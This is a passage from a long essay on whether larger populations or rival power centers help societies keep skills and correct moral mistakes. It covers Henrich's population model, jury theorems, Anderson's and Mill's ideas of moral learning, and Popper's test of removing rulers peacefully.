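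Critics dispute most of this history. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easily made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are harder to make. They also handed down many songs, dances and stories. Dwight Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) had already concluded that the Tasmanian data don't support the model.

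Henrich and several other defenders replied later in 2016 but left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues say that little in the theory depends on this one example. That seems right, and it also means that Tasmania is more useful as an illustration of the model than as a test of it.

### Tests on islands and in laboratories

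Comparing several islands tests the effect of population on technology better than studying one. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tools, which is roughly what one would expect if the number of kinds grows with the logarithm of population.

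Mark Collard, a critic of Henrich's model, and his colleagues found a similar pattern in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Across 40 small farming and herding societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of food shortages, a rival explanation, accounted for no additional variation.

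The link between population and toolkits mostly disappears among hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation, and only two, Kline and Boyd's and Collard's, supported population as the explanation. Even those two results might reflect specialization, since larger societies have more people who can work full-time at one craft. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

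Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies counted the wrong people. N is the number of people who share information, and hunter-gatherers on a continent may learn from neighbors far outside their own group. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) supports this with a simulation in which scattered camps kept complex culture as long as they adopted enough from distant camps. The reply is fair because Henrich had defined N this way from the start. But unless researchers measure contact separately, defenders can explain away any negative result by saying the true N was different.

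Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. In larger groups, the tools got worse less often and improved more often. Small groups were much more likely to abandon the complex tool, which earned more, for the simple one.

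In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) passed skills down a chain of ten laboratory "generations", in which each learner could study the work of either one predecessor or five. Skill at an image-editing task rose steadily over the generations when learners had five predecessors to study, and didn't improve at all when they had one. In another experiment, which began with experts at tying knots, learners with one predecessor lost the skill faster than those with five. By the last generation, everyone who had five predecessors to study was better than everyone who had one.

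Having more people to learn from doesn't always help, though. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Of these groups, only those who saw one predecessor's plane improved over the generations, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. Seeing several planes may have overloaded people's memory and made it harder to copy the good features.

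The experiments are the best evidence that having more people to learn from can protect a skill. They don't show that 83 or 616 is the right threshold for any real skill, because those figures depend on the ratio α/β, which very few people have tried to measure outside a laboratory.

### Whom people copy

The model depends on learners copying the best performer, but Vaesen and colleagues point out that children in small societies often learn from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if everyone copies only a parent or the majority. If people copy at random, it matters only within a certain range of sizes. They add that people can make up for a shortage of talent by practicing more, and that a village whose nets catch 90 fish instead of 100 may accept the smaller catch.

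Henrich had considered parents in his original paper. If learners copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill becomes

p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

As long as p is above zero, lowering it makes skill change more slowly and leaves the threshold the same. But the formula assumes that children copy their parents without loss on average, since skill stays constant when p is zero. If copying a parent lost as much skill as copying a master, the threshold at α/β = 5 would be about 7,000 people when p is one half, rather than 83, with the model's other approximations unchanged.

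Henrich and colleagues also argue that people actually learn in two stages. Children learn the basics from their parents, and later copy somebody else if that person is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, say they learned most skills from their parents, but young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from famous shamans. In a larger population, a young person is more likely to meet somebody worth copying.

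For crafts, the two-stage account seems more plausible than one in which people copy only their parents, because anyone can see who succeeds, such as which hunters bring home an elephant.

### From toolmakers to power centers

N counts people who learn and teach, not governments. Solving the threshold formula for α/β gives the hardest skill that a group can sustain, which is ln N + 0.577:

| People who learn from one another | Highest α/β they can sustain |
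|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 1 billion | 21.3 |

One or two large states could therefore easily satisfy the model. If anything, fewer and larger groups do better in it. Ten thousand people who all learn from one another can sustain a skill with a ratio of 9.8, but if they split into 50 isolated groups of 200, the limit in each group falls to 5.9. Contact between the groups removes this disadvantage. In the experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), large and partially connected populations did best.

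Rival powers may keep what they know to themselves, leaving each with only its own people to draw on. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) models this problem and identifies three ways in which sharing can still evolve: among relatives, between partners who choose each other, and through competition between groups. The first does not apply to hostile governments, and the second does not apply if there are only two of them, because neither can look for a better partner.

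Applying any of this to moral knowledge extends the model. Henrich's 2004 paper mentions beliefs but tests the formula only on tools and the skills that go with them. According to *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), his later book, *The Secret of Our Success*, makes a wider claim about the social products of culture as well as the technological ones. That wider claim still doesn't provide a threshold for moral judgment.

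The extension would matter if only a few people's judgment shaped a society's values. Five leaders who learned how to govern mainly from one another would have an N of 5, however many people they ruled. Leaders could end up in this position if AI systems replaced the officials and officers they now need, since those people also pass on standards of how to do the job.

Losing a moral tradition because nobody practiced it would also matter. Running a fair trial, organizing a strike and refusing an unlawful order all take know-how that people learn partly from those who have done these things. If a government bans strikes for sixty years, almost everyone who knew how to organize one will have died by the end, so the government doesn't have to convince anyone that strikes are wrong.

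A society can recover some of what it has lost from records. Henrich and colleagues describe a fine weaving technique that disappeared from Tonga after European contact, and that weavers began to reconstruct from a tattered piece in a museum. Another society that still has the practice can help more. Russia abolished jury trials after the 1917 revolution and brought them back in 1993. By then hardly anyone there had served on a jury, but many other countries had never stopped using juries. This is a reason to want more than one power center even if a single one has plenty of people, provided the others don't ban the same things.

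The extension's weakest premise is that people copy the best. Hunters can compare catches, but nobody has a comparable measure of moral judgment, so people may copy whoever is most admired or do what most others do. Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people copied successful individuals more when some options clearly paid better, but copied the majority more when the aim was to coordinate. Many moral norms resemble the coordination task. If people learn them mainly by conforming, a billion learners may be no better than a thousand at improving them.

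Even when people copy the most successful among them, they get better only at what they already count as success. The slave-trading powers of 1750 had more than enough people to keep improving the skills of the trade, such as navigation and marine insurance, but nobody learned from those improvements that the trade was wrong.

Copying between AI systems may work differently, since a computer can duplicate a trained model exactly. In Henrich's terms, α and β would both be zero, so copying would neither degrade nor improve a skill, whatever the value of N. A single power center could preserve a moral tradition stored this way indefinitely, but any mistakes in it would also persist unless someone deliberately changed it.

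## Whether the theorems apply to moral questions

Every formal result so far relies on a measure of success. Condorcet's judges vote on a question that has a correct answer, Hong and Page's agents can tell when they have reached a higher point on the ring, and Zollman's doctors can count how many patients recover. Moral judgments are much harder to check. The slave-trading governments of 1750 could count ships, deaths and profits, but they could not have learned how much a captive's freedom mattered by counting.

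### Whether there is a correct answer

Some critics of jury theorems think that political questions often have no true answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite the economist Duncan Black and the political theorist David Miller as examples. On this view, political choices express values or preferences, so a majority's choice need not be more accurate than a minority's. Festenstein writes in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* that followers of the philosophers Hannah Arendt and John Rawls also try to keep truth and politics apart. If the skeptics are right, the governments of 1750 could have been wrong about how many captives died at sea, but they made no moral mistake that a dissenter could have discovered.

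Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that whether a question has a correct answer depends on how one puts it. Before the 2016 referendum on the European Union, someone could have asked British voters whether they preferred to stay, which is only a question about what they wanted. Someone could also have asked whether membership was better for the United Kingdom, and voters could have gotten that wrong. The ballot asked whether the country "should" remain, and whether that has a correct answer depends on what "should" means and on what one thinks morality is.

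The truth might also be relative to a group, consisting of whatever most of its members prefer. Voters can be wrong about this too, because they may misjudge what others want or even what they want themselves. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that large groups are likely to find this kind of truth under plausible conditions. Dietrich also allows for a correct answer where voters share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, as when they all want the cheaper of two day trips but disagree about which one that is.

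The right answer then depends on who belongs to the group. If the five slave-trading governments were the whole group and all wanted the trade, they were right by definition. Including the enslaved might not have changed the result, because the free people of the five countries far outnumbered them. A head count also gives no extra weight to those with the most to lose.

If moral error is what people would reject after reasoning well from the facts, a present majority can be wrong by its own standards. But a jury theorem applies only if everyone's reflection would lead to the same conclusion and people's current judgments are more likely than not to match it. Reflection doesn't reliably lead people to the same conclusion. American slaveholders and white abolitionists both accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of human beings before God, but disagreed about what followed. They also shared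 enough racist and authoritarian assumptions that careful reasoning from them did not clearly favor abolition. Two powers with different starting values might each reflect perfectly and still disagree, in which case their disagreement wouldn't show that either had made a mistake.

Realists don't have this problem, because they think the same answer is correct for everyone. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, takes this position and considers Nazis who sincerely believed they were improving the world. Williams thinks that their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but that their lives were still moral failures. Jury theorems fit realism best, although realism also allows for mistakes that would survive any amount of reflection.

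### Whether moral judges are better than chance

Even if moral questions have correct answers, the jury theorems apply only if judges tend to get them right. The philosopher David Estlund questioned whether they do, raising what Dietrich and Spiekermann call the disjunction problem. A town might choose between a road bridge and a footbridge, or between one particular road bridge, with two lanes, plants and no street lights, and every other possible bridge. That particular bridge could be the best and still seem an unlikely answer, just as any exact guess about the number of corn flakes in a bowl seems unlikely even when it is right. Voters may therefore be right less than half the time when the narrow option is correct.

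Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that this happens only when one option is much more specific than the other, and that voters can still be right most of the time overall. Suppose the more specific option is best in one case out of ten, and each voter recognizes it 30% of the time when it is best and rejects it 95% of the time when it isn't. Each voter is then right in 88.5% of all cases. The majority in a very large group is right in 90%, but only because it rejects the more specific option every time, even when that option is best.

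Moral errors often have this structure. A society follows thousands of practices, and the claim that any one of them is a grave wrong will usually seem unlikely. People who are right about nearly all their practices may reject every such claim, including the few that are true.

Williams gives two arguments that present-day Western societies are probably making at least one such mistake. The first is inductive. Nearly every past society had serious moral blind spots, and many of the people who did terrible things seem to have believed in what they were doing. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that his own generation is the first to get everything right. (He admits that he is not a historian and that his view of past wrongdoers' sincerity is largely an impression.)

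His second argument is that a society can be badly wrong in many ways. It could be mistaken about who matters morally, how to punish criminals, how much it owes the poor of other countries, or something nobody has yet thought to question. If someone is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices is acceptable, and the possible errors are independent, they should be only about 46% confident (0.95¹⁵) that all fifteen are.

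That figure depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all fifteen practices rest on the same principle, they may be either all right or all wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as low as 5%. If no two of the errors can occur together, the chance rises to 75%. Williams points out that some possible errors exclude one another, since a society can't punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks that fifteen is far too short a list.

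Neither argument implies that people are worse than chance at moral questions in general. Someone who is right about fourteen practices out of fifteen is a good judge by most standards. But the remaining mistake may be one that almost everyone makes, and it may feel no different from the fourteen correct judgments. Knowing the error rate doesn't help to find the mistake, and reversing all fifteen judgments would replace one mistake with fourteen.

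Williams writes for fellow realists, but the inductive argument also works if we define error as what people would reject on reflection, as long as past societies would have rejected some of their own practices.

### When agreement between traditions is evidence

Agreement between separate moral traditions is weaker evidence for a conclusion than it may seem, because moral judgments have common causes even when the people making them have never met. Natural selection probably favored parents who cared more about their own children than about strangers' children, so societies would tend to agree about this partiality whether or not it is justified. Shared culture and shared interests can have the same effect. For example, two governments with different religions and no contact may both defend a practice because both profit from it.

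Agreement is evidence to the extent that the traditions would have been less likely to agree if they were wrong. Suppose that a practice profits everyone with the power to forbid it. Each tradition accepts the practice with probability 0.95 if it is sound and 0.90 if it is wrong. Acceptance then tells us very little, because it was likely either way. Condemnation is twice as likely if the practice is wrong (0.10 against 0.05). If the odds were even to begin with, the verdicts change them as follows:

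| Verdicts | Probability that the practice is wrong |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| Ten independent traditions accept it | 37% |
| One tradition condemns it | 67% |
| Ten independent traditions accept it and one condemns it | 54% |
| Fifty independent traditions accept it and one condemns it | 12% |
| Fifty traditions accept it, all following the same source, and one condemns it | 65% |

It takes thirteen independent acceptances to outweigh a single condemnation. A majority vote would count them equally and uphold the practice in nearly every case, whether it was sound or wrong. But fifty independent acceptances do outweigh one condemnation, so a lone dissenter isn't automatically right. I chose these probabilities only for illustration. The result depends on critics condemning wrong practices more often than sound ones, because a critic who condemns everything provides no evidence about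 any particular practice.

Versions of the Golden Rule appear in early Confucian and Jewish teaching. The two traditions developed far apart, so shared culture is unlikely to explain the agreement. A better explanation is that almost any group does better if its members treat each other as they would like to be treated. Someone who thinks moral rules are just the terms on which people can live together may see the agreement as close to proof that the rule is correct, though a realist may want more evidence.

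### Anderson's alternative

*The epistemology of democracy* (2006), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, compares Condorcet's theorem and Hong and Page's theorem with a third model of democracy, from the American philosopher John Dewey. He saw democracy as a kind of experiment in which people adopt a policy, live with the results, complain about them and try something else. Anderson prefers this model because it includes the participants' different experiences, discussion as well as voting, and feedback through regular elections and protests, whereas a Condorcet jury votes once and never finds out whether it was right.

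Dewey's model still needs a way to tell a better moral view from a merely newer one. Most people today believe that the world learned something when it turned against slavery, but they can't prove this by pointing out that the new view agrees with their own. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms through learning, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. We can judge courts in a similar way, since we can tell that a judge took a bribe without knowing the right verdict.

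One such process is the removal of bias. Anderson argues that power is a major source of moral bias, because people with power over others tend to misjudge in their own favor and can ignore those who object. Self-serving judgment is common even among people without much power. The Constructive Dialogue Institute's *Foundations in Constructive Dialogue Public Cohort* cites a national survey in which half the respondents rated their own morals at 90 or more out of 100. But when people without much power behave badly, they usually hear about it from someone they have to take seriously.

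One legal defense of slavery shows how such a bias can work. It held that captors in a just war could have killed their prisoners, so enslaving them was a kind of mercy. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown writes in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people began to treat this argument as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century. A reader can see why the argument would appeal to slaveholders without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

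Anderson's other process is experiments in living, a term from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, as long as they don't injure others, because practice shows what each is worth. Mill had learned this from his own life. His father had brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian philosophy, and at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about. He realized that he would not, and became depressed. He remained a utilitarian but came to give poetry and feeling a much larger place in a good life. He changed his view because he found that he couldn't live well by it, not because anyone had refuted it by argument.

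Mill's experiments mostly affect the people who choose them, so the experimenter is well placed to judge the result, but an experimenter whose choices harm others is badly placed to do so. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help set them up and interpret them. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried new labor systems after slavery, and disputes between freed people and those in charge helped shape how their societies understood freedom. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm small plots of their own. A planter who measured success by sugar production could call this a failure, while a family growing its own food could see the same result as the whole point of being free.

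In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams makes a related argument that social movements contribute to moral inquiry as well as political change, with examples from abolitionism to #MeToo.

One difficulty for Anderson's account is that people who lose a privilege can also complain of harm. Williams notes that Southern slaveholders were right that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. Their mistake was to think this harm could outweigh the wrong of slavery. Listening to everyone affected isn't enough, because someone still has to weigh the complaints. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018) describes her view of what people owe each other as broadly contractualist. Contractualists ask which rules people could justify to one another, and a slaveholder would struggle to justify slavery to the people he enslaved. This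 seems a good answer, but it depends on a moral premise that a slaveholder might reject.

Resting a general theory on the history of slavery is also risky, because everyone now agrees about the outcome. That history doesn't fit the theory perfectly either. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied the British antislavery campaign for lessons about animal advocacy, finds that enslaved people had only a limited role in it up to 1807. Brown adds that the campaigners did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted. A society can apparently begin to correct a mistake before the people harmed by it have much of a say, though enslaved people's resistance was essential in some places, above all in Haiti.

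### Slavery and eating animals

Brown doubts that slavery is a clear case of a mistake that almost nobody could see. He says that nearly every ethical or religious system has described slavery as "against nature" in some form, and that people then found reasons to permit it. Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, similarly describes an old consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil. Brown's claim has exceptions, such as Aristotle, who argued that some people were slaves by nature. But to the extent that the claim is true, the traditions' unease is better evidence about whether slavery is wrong than their acceptance is, because nobody benefited from feeling uneasy.

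The competence of past judges then depends on which question we ask. A majority might have agreed that slavery was a misfortune for the enslaved and still voted against giving it up. Brown considers this gap between seeing a wrong and acting on it a normal part of moral life, and adding more judges does not close it.

Brown compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks people already know to be cruel and do anyway. Many people would deny this, so eating animals is a better test of what the theorems can do when a question is still open. Some of the dispute is factual, such as how much a pig can feel. Williams calculates that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering roughly 100 million pigs in the United States each year is a moral catastrophe. Science may improve the estimate of how conscious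 pigs are, but it can't show that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness.

Almost all societies eat meat, and almost all of their members benefit from it or think that they do, so their agreement that eating meat is acceptable is weak evidence, for the same reason as in the table above. Jains have condemned meat-eating for more than two thousand years, and they give up something by doing so. But strict Jains also avoid onions and potatoes, partly because harvesting them kills small organisms, so their condemnation of meat is less informative than the same condemnation from a tradition that objected to little.

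Anderson's method is also hard to apply when those affected can't argue for their own interests. A pig can struggle and squeal, but it can't dispute a farmer's account of whether a new kind of pen is an improvement. Someone has to speak for it and may get its interests wrong. The same is true of small children and future generations. AI systems that might have interests of their own present a further difficulty, because their developers have a great deal of control over what they say about those interests.

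Abortion shows why noticing possible errors may not settle a question. Both sides already have prominent advocates, so another power center probably wouldn't notice anything new. Comparing countries with different abortion laws can show how a ban affects women's health, but not whether a fetus has a right to life. There is also no safe side to err on. As Williams points out, if fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States permits about a million wrongful killings a year. If they have no moral importance, a culture that teaches otherwise may be pressing a similar number of women to continue unplanned pregnancies.

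### Counting votes and hearing dissent

Jury theorems give only weak support for deciding moral questions by majority vote. The support is strongest when the question is mostly factual, such as how many people a policy will harm, and when the voters have no common stake in the answer. Otherwise, a large majority may reflect only a shared upbringing or source of profit. Other good reasons to accept majority decisions, such as fairness and peace, don't make the majority more likely to be right.

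The argument for keeping rare moral views alive needs fewer assumptions. It requires only that some serious mistakes are visible to just a few people at first, and it holds even if nobody knows which view is correct or how reliable each judge is. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter criticizes theories of democracy that give too much importance to a correct answer, because they tend to treat people who still disagree after a decision as simply mistaken. Continued disagreement may draw attention to something the majority hasn't understood.

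Most rare moral views are probably wrong, and some are dangerous, so this is an argument for letting people defend them rather than for acting on them. The argument for hearing from people who say a practice harms them is stronger, because they often know facts that others don't and have less reason than those who benefit to explain the harm away.

Williams adds that a society must be able to change its practices once it recognizes a mistake. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have turned out to be wrong. He recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

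One state could in principle meet all of these conditions, while five companies that profited from the same practice might meet none if the people it harmed could not challenge them. Rulers can also listen to every complaint and do nothing, so the people they rule need a way to make them act.

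## Popper's test of peaceful removal, and rival powers as a substitute

The philosopher Karl Popper thought it more important that people can remove bad rulers than that they choose good ones. He had seen democracy collapse in his native Austria and across Europe before he published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He complained that political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted them to ask instead how people can organize their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage.

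Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, divided states into only two forms, according to whether the people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. This test doesn't depend on what a state calls itself. Britain, Denmark and Norway passed it as monarchies, and the German Democratic Republic failed it even though it held elections. A longer version of the criterion, which *The Flattering Myth* quotes, adds that a democracy must limit its rulers' powers, because a majority can be tyrannical too.

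### The argument from fallibility

Popper's political test grew out of his theory of knowledge. In his lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, he compared the question of who should rule with the question of which source of knowledge is the most reliable. Both, he thought, invite people to look for an authority that doesn't exist. Together with his essays on democracy, the lecture gives roughly this argument:

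1. Everyone makes mistakes, alone and in groups. To be mistaken is to miss the truth, so there is a truth to miss, even if nobody can be certain of having found it.
2. No source of knowledge is free of error, and no method of choosing rulers always picks good ones. People have even voted dictators into power.
3. Nothing marks a belief as certainly true, but people can sometimes recognize a false one, for example when it contradicts something else they believe.
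4. Errors come to light through criticism. People should criticize their own ideas if they can, but if they fail to, others may do it for them.
5. Rulers can ignore criticism. A government has a strong incentive to satisfy people who can throw it out, and loses that incentive if it knows they can't.
6. Removing a ruler by force costs lives. People therefore need a peaceful way to do it, and a majority vote is the best one so far invented.

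Step 4 leaves room for a rival power to criticize a government that doesn't criticize itself. Step 5 is why this may not be enough.

Popper did not claim that the majority is right, or even that it is usually right. A small model shows how much his argument can do without that claim. Suppose that half of all new governments are bad. At each election, voters dismiss a bad government with probability b and a good one with probability g. In the long run, changes from bad to good must be as frequent as changes from good to bad, so if x is the share of terms under bad governments,

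x × b × ½ = (1 − x) × g × ½, which gives x = g/(b + g).

A run of bad government ends at any given election with probability b/2, so it lasts 2/b terms on average.

| Voters | Share of terms under bad governments | Average run of bad government |
|---|---|---|
| Good judges (b = 0.9, g = 0.1) | 10% | 2.2 terms |
| Slightly better than chance (0.6, 0.4) | 40% | 3.3 terms |
| No better than chance (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4 terms |
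| Worse than chance (0.4, 0.6) | 60% | 5 terms |

Elections improve the average government only if voters judge better than chance. But even voters who judge badly make it very unlikely that any bad government will last for ever, whereas a state that can't dismiss its rulers has an even chance of being stuck with a bad one. Popper's test therefore protects better against lock-in than against ordinary misrule. However, the model assumes that half of the replacements are good. If every available replacement makes the same mistake, voters can't correct it by dismissing governments.

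### From rulers to policies

The physicist David Deutsch extended the test in *The Beginning of Infinity*, judging a political system by how easily people can remove bad policies as well as bad rulers. This test is harder to pass because a policy can outlast many rulers. Britain changed its prime minister more than a dozen times between 1750 and 1800, and the slave trade continued under all of them.

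Deutsch thinks people learn most from a policy when somebody proposed it, carried it out in full and has to take the blame if it fails. This makes him suspicious of compromise. If two parties settle on a tax neither believed in, they learn nothing from its failure, since each can say its own plan would have worked.

Deutsch applies the same reasoning to constitutions. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that American checks and balances spread responsibility so widely that nobody is ever to blame, whereas the British system concentrates it in the government. He admitted that this concentration broke down after the Brexit referendum, when the government, Parliament and the courts blamed one another until an election produced a majority.

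Popper was less consistent on this point, since he also wanted other powers to balance the rulers. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016), a restatement of his view, recommends spreading power widely among conflicting centers. This is hard to combine with removal by voters, because the more centers can block or alter a decision, the harder it is for voters to know whom to dismiss for it.

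### Two parties or many

Popper preferred two large parties to many small ones because he wanted responsibility to be clear. He opposed proportional representation, under which each party's share of the seats matches its share of the votes. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he argued that it multiplies parties and so makes coalition governments inevitable. Each partner in a coalition is only partly responsible for what the government does, and voters get used to holding nobody responsible.

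A party that voters have rejected may also stay in office. Suppose a governing party falls from 55% of the vote to 45% and forms a coalition with a party that won 6%. The same leader stays in office even though most voters chose another party. The small partner can later switch sides and bring down the government without an election, as the Free Democrats did in West Germany in 1982, five years before *Der Spiegel* published Popper's first essay on the subject.

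Popper's other reason was that defeat forces a party to examine itself. In a two-party system, losing a few percent of the vote can mean losing power, and a party that loses two or three times in a row may search frantically for new ideas. With many parties, the same loss looks like a passing dip in popularity. He concluded that voters need "no more than two fully accountable competing parties" to pass judgment on a government. He thought the opposition should be as strong as possible, because voters may otherwise keep a bad government for lack of a better alternative.

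Later Popperians repeat these arguments. *Proportional representation and the open society* (2010) adds that coalition government makes it very hard to keep a party with some loyal supporters out of power, however bad its ideas. Forrester (2019), in *Proportional representation*, prefers the British system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, because it makes parties and policies easier to remove.

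Defenders of proportional representation have good replies to much of this:

- **Majorities:** *What’s wrong with Popper’s case against PR?* (2018), a Canadian blog post, points out that governing parties under district systems rarely win a majority of votes either. A coalition of parties with 40% and 20% at least has 60% of voters behind its members. (The post concedes that they may not like the combination, just as someone who likes apples may not want them mixed with pears.)
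- **Wrong verdicts:** The foreword to Baston's *Proportional Representation Myths* cites a British election in which the Conservatives won more votes than Labour in England but 92 fewer seats. A clear verdict isn't much use if it goes against the votes.
- **Small groups:** *Answering Objections to Proportional Representation* notes that swing voters in the United States Congress had enormous power over the health-care reform of 2009, without any proportional representation.
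- **Personal responsibility:** Popper complained that voters can choose only a party, not a person they trust. That is true of some party lists, but under the single transferable vote people rank individual candidates. *Fair votes in practice* (2023) finds that this system gives voters more choice than lists do, and better local representation.

Two-party systems can blur responsibility as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one party seldom controls the American presidency and both chambers of Congress at once, so voters often can't tell whom to blame. Popper conceded that larger parties are less democratic internally, and he did not advise every democracy to give up proportional representation.

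Popper's best point is about how defeat changes a party, but this effect has a drawback. The British Labour Party lost four elections in a row from 1979 and then dropped its commitment to public ownership of industry, which fits his account well. But losing shows a party only what voters want. Two parties competing for the same voters may become more alike, and then neither will attack a mistake that most of those voters share. A small party can win seats by attacking it. Popper replied that moral and religious ideas can compete outside parliament and influence the parties from there. That may be enough if the press and other institutions are open, but then mistakes are noticed mostly outside the two parties.

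Popper's ideal two-party state has a single power center with a replacement ready, because the opposition can't make policy until it wins an election.

### What a rival can do from outside

A rival power can criticize a government, show its people another way to live, shelter its dissidents, compete with it for people and trade, or fight it, but none of these is the same as dismissing the government.

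Governments do care what outsiders think. *Iran's Peculiar Election*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes autocrats who turn elections into empty gestures meant largely for foreign audiences. Foreign criticism affected these rulers' behavior, but the result was sham elections.

Shelter abroad can keep a dissenting view alive until it has a chance at home. John Locke, whose ideas about government by consent became central to liberal politics, fled from England to the Dutch Republic in 1683 and published his main works only after his return in 1689. But shelter can also help a ruler get rid of critics. East Germany let the singer Wolf Biermann give a concert in Cologne in 1976 and then refused to let him back in.

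Competition gives ordinary people a way to escape a bad ruler without waiting for a majority. Samuel Kuypers (2026), in *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, extends Popper's criterion from avoiding violence to minimizing all the burdens of replacing bad rulers, including delay and the effort of becoming well informed. He thinks this favors decentralization, as in Switzerland, where cantons compete for taxpayers. He recognizes that leaving is sometimes not a real option, as with children, who can hardly replace their parents. The same is true of prisoners, people too poor to move and, above all, the enslaved.

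Employees can even undo a removal by threatening to leave. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to remove him, but in practice the employees could overrule it, partly because a rival company would take them.

Fighting can remove a government, but it does great harm, and the new government is not always better. Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BCE and replaced its democracy with a brutal oligarchy. Rivals may also fight to keep each other in power, as when Russia sent an army in 1849 to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary.

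Two cases come close to peaceful removal from outside. Popper traced British democracy to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which began when William of Orange landed in England with a largely Dutch army. King James II fled after little fighting, but his supporters then fought a bloody war in Ireland. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West, and huge crowds at home demanded change. The East German government gave way almost without violence, two years after Popper had cited it as his example of a state that was not a democracy. Outsiders made the East German revolution much easier, but East Germans still had to carry it out, and the Soviet Union had to decide not to stop them.

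### Four imagined worlds

The difference between removal and rivalry is easier to see if we vary them separately across four imaginary worlds. Each world has the same number of people and follows a harmful practice that few of them question.

| World | Who notices | Who decides | Who corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power with elections | Its own critics | Its voters | A new government, everywhere at once |
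| Two powers without elections | Exiles and the rival's officials | Each ruler | Each ruler, or a revolt or war |
| Two powers with elections | Critics in both, who can compare results | Each electorate | A new government in each |
| Fifty small autocracies | Probably someone, somewhere | Each ruler | Each ruler, while some subjects leave |

**One power with elections** can correct its errors well if it has free speech. Critics only have to persuade enough voters, and no ruler can veto the result. But everyone lives under the same policy, so critics can't point to the results in another country that has already ended the practice they oppose. They also have nowhere to go if the majority turns on them.

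Two powers without elections may notice each other's faults, except the ones they share. An exile can publish in one country what the other forbids. Correction still depends on a ruler changing his mind, and he may refuse because the advice comes from an enemy. If both rulers profit from a bad practice, they can also agree to return each other's dissidents, which would leave critics worse off than under a single power with elections.

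**Two powers with elections** have the advantages of both elections and rivalry. If one country ends the practice, voters in the other can see what happened and demand the same. But the two electorates may not be independent. If they have the same culture and interests, both may vote for the practice indefinitely.

Fifty small autocracies are likely to produce exceptions. Suppose that each ruler independently has a 10% chance of ending the practice within a generation, and that a single elected power has the same chance. On average, a tenth of the world's people will escape the practice either way. But the single power will probably correct nothing, while at least one of the fifty autocracies will almost certainly end the practice. The others, about 45 on average, will continue it. What happens next depends on whether their people can hear about the exceptions and move there. In 1782 the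 playwright Friedrich Schiller fled to Mannheim, in another German state, because the Duke of Württemberg had forbidden him to write plays. Fleeing freed Schiller, but the duke ruled everyone else in Württemberg until he died.

### Where removal fails

Voters can share the mistake. In a passage from his book that Eliason quotes, Deutsch hopes that people will find and change ideas that nobody questions today. But an idea that nobody questions never becomes an election issue, so elections don't help correct it until a critic, at home or abroad, notices the mistake.

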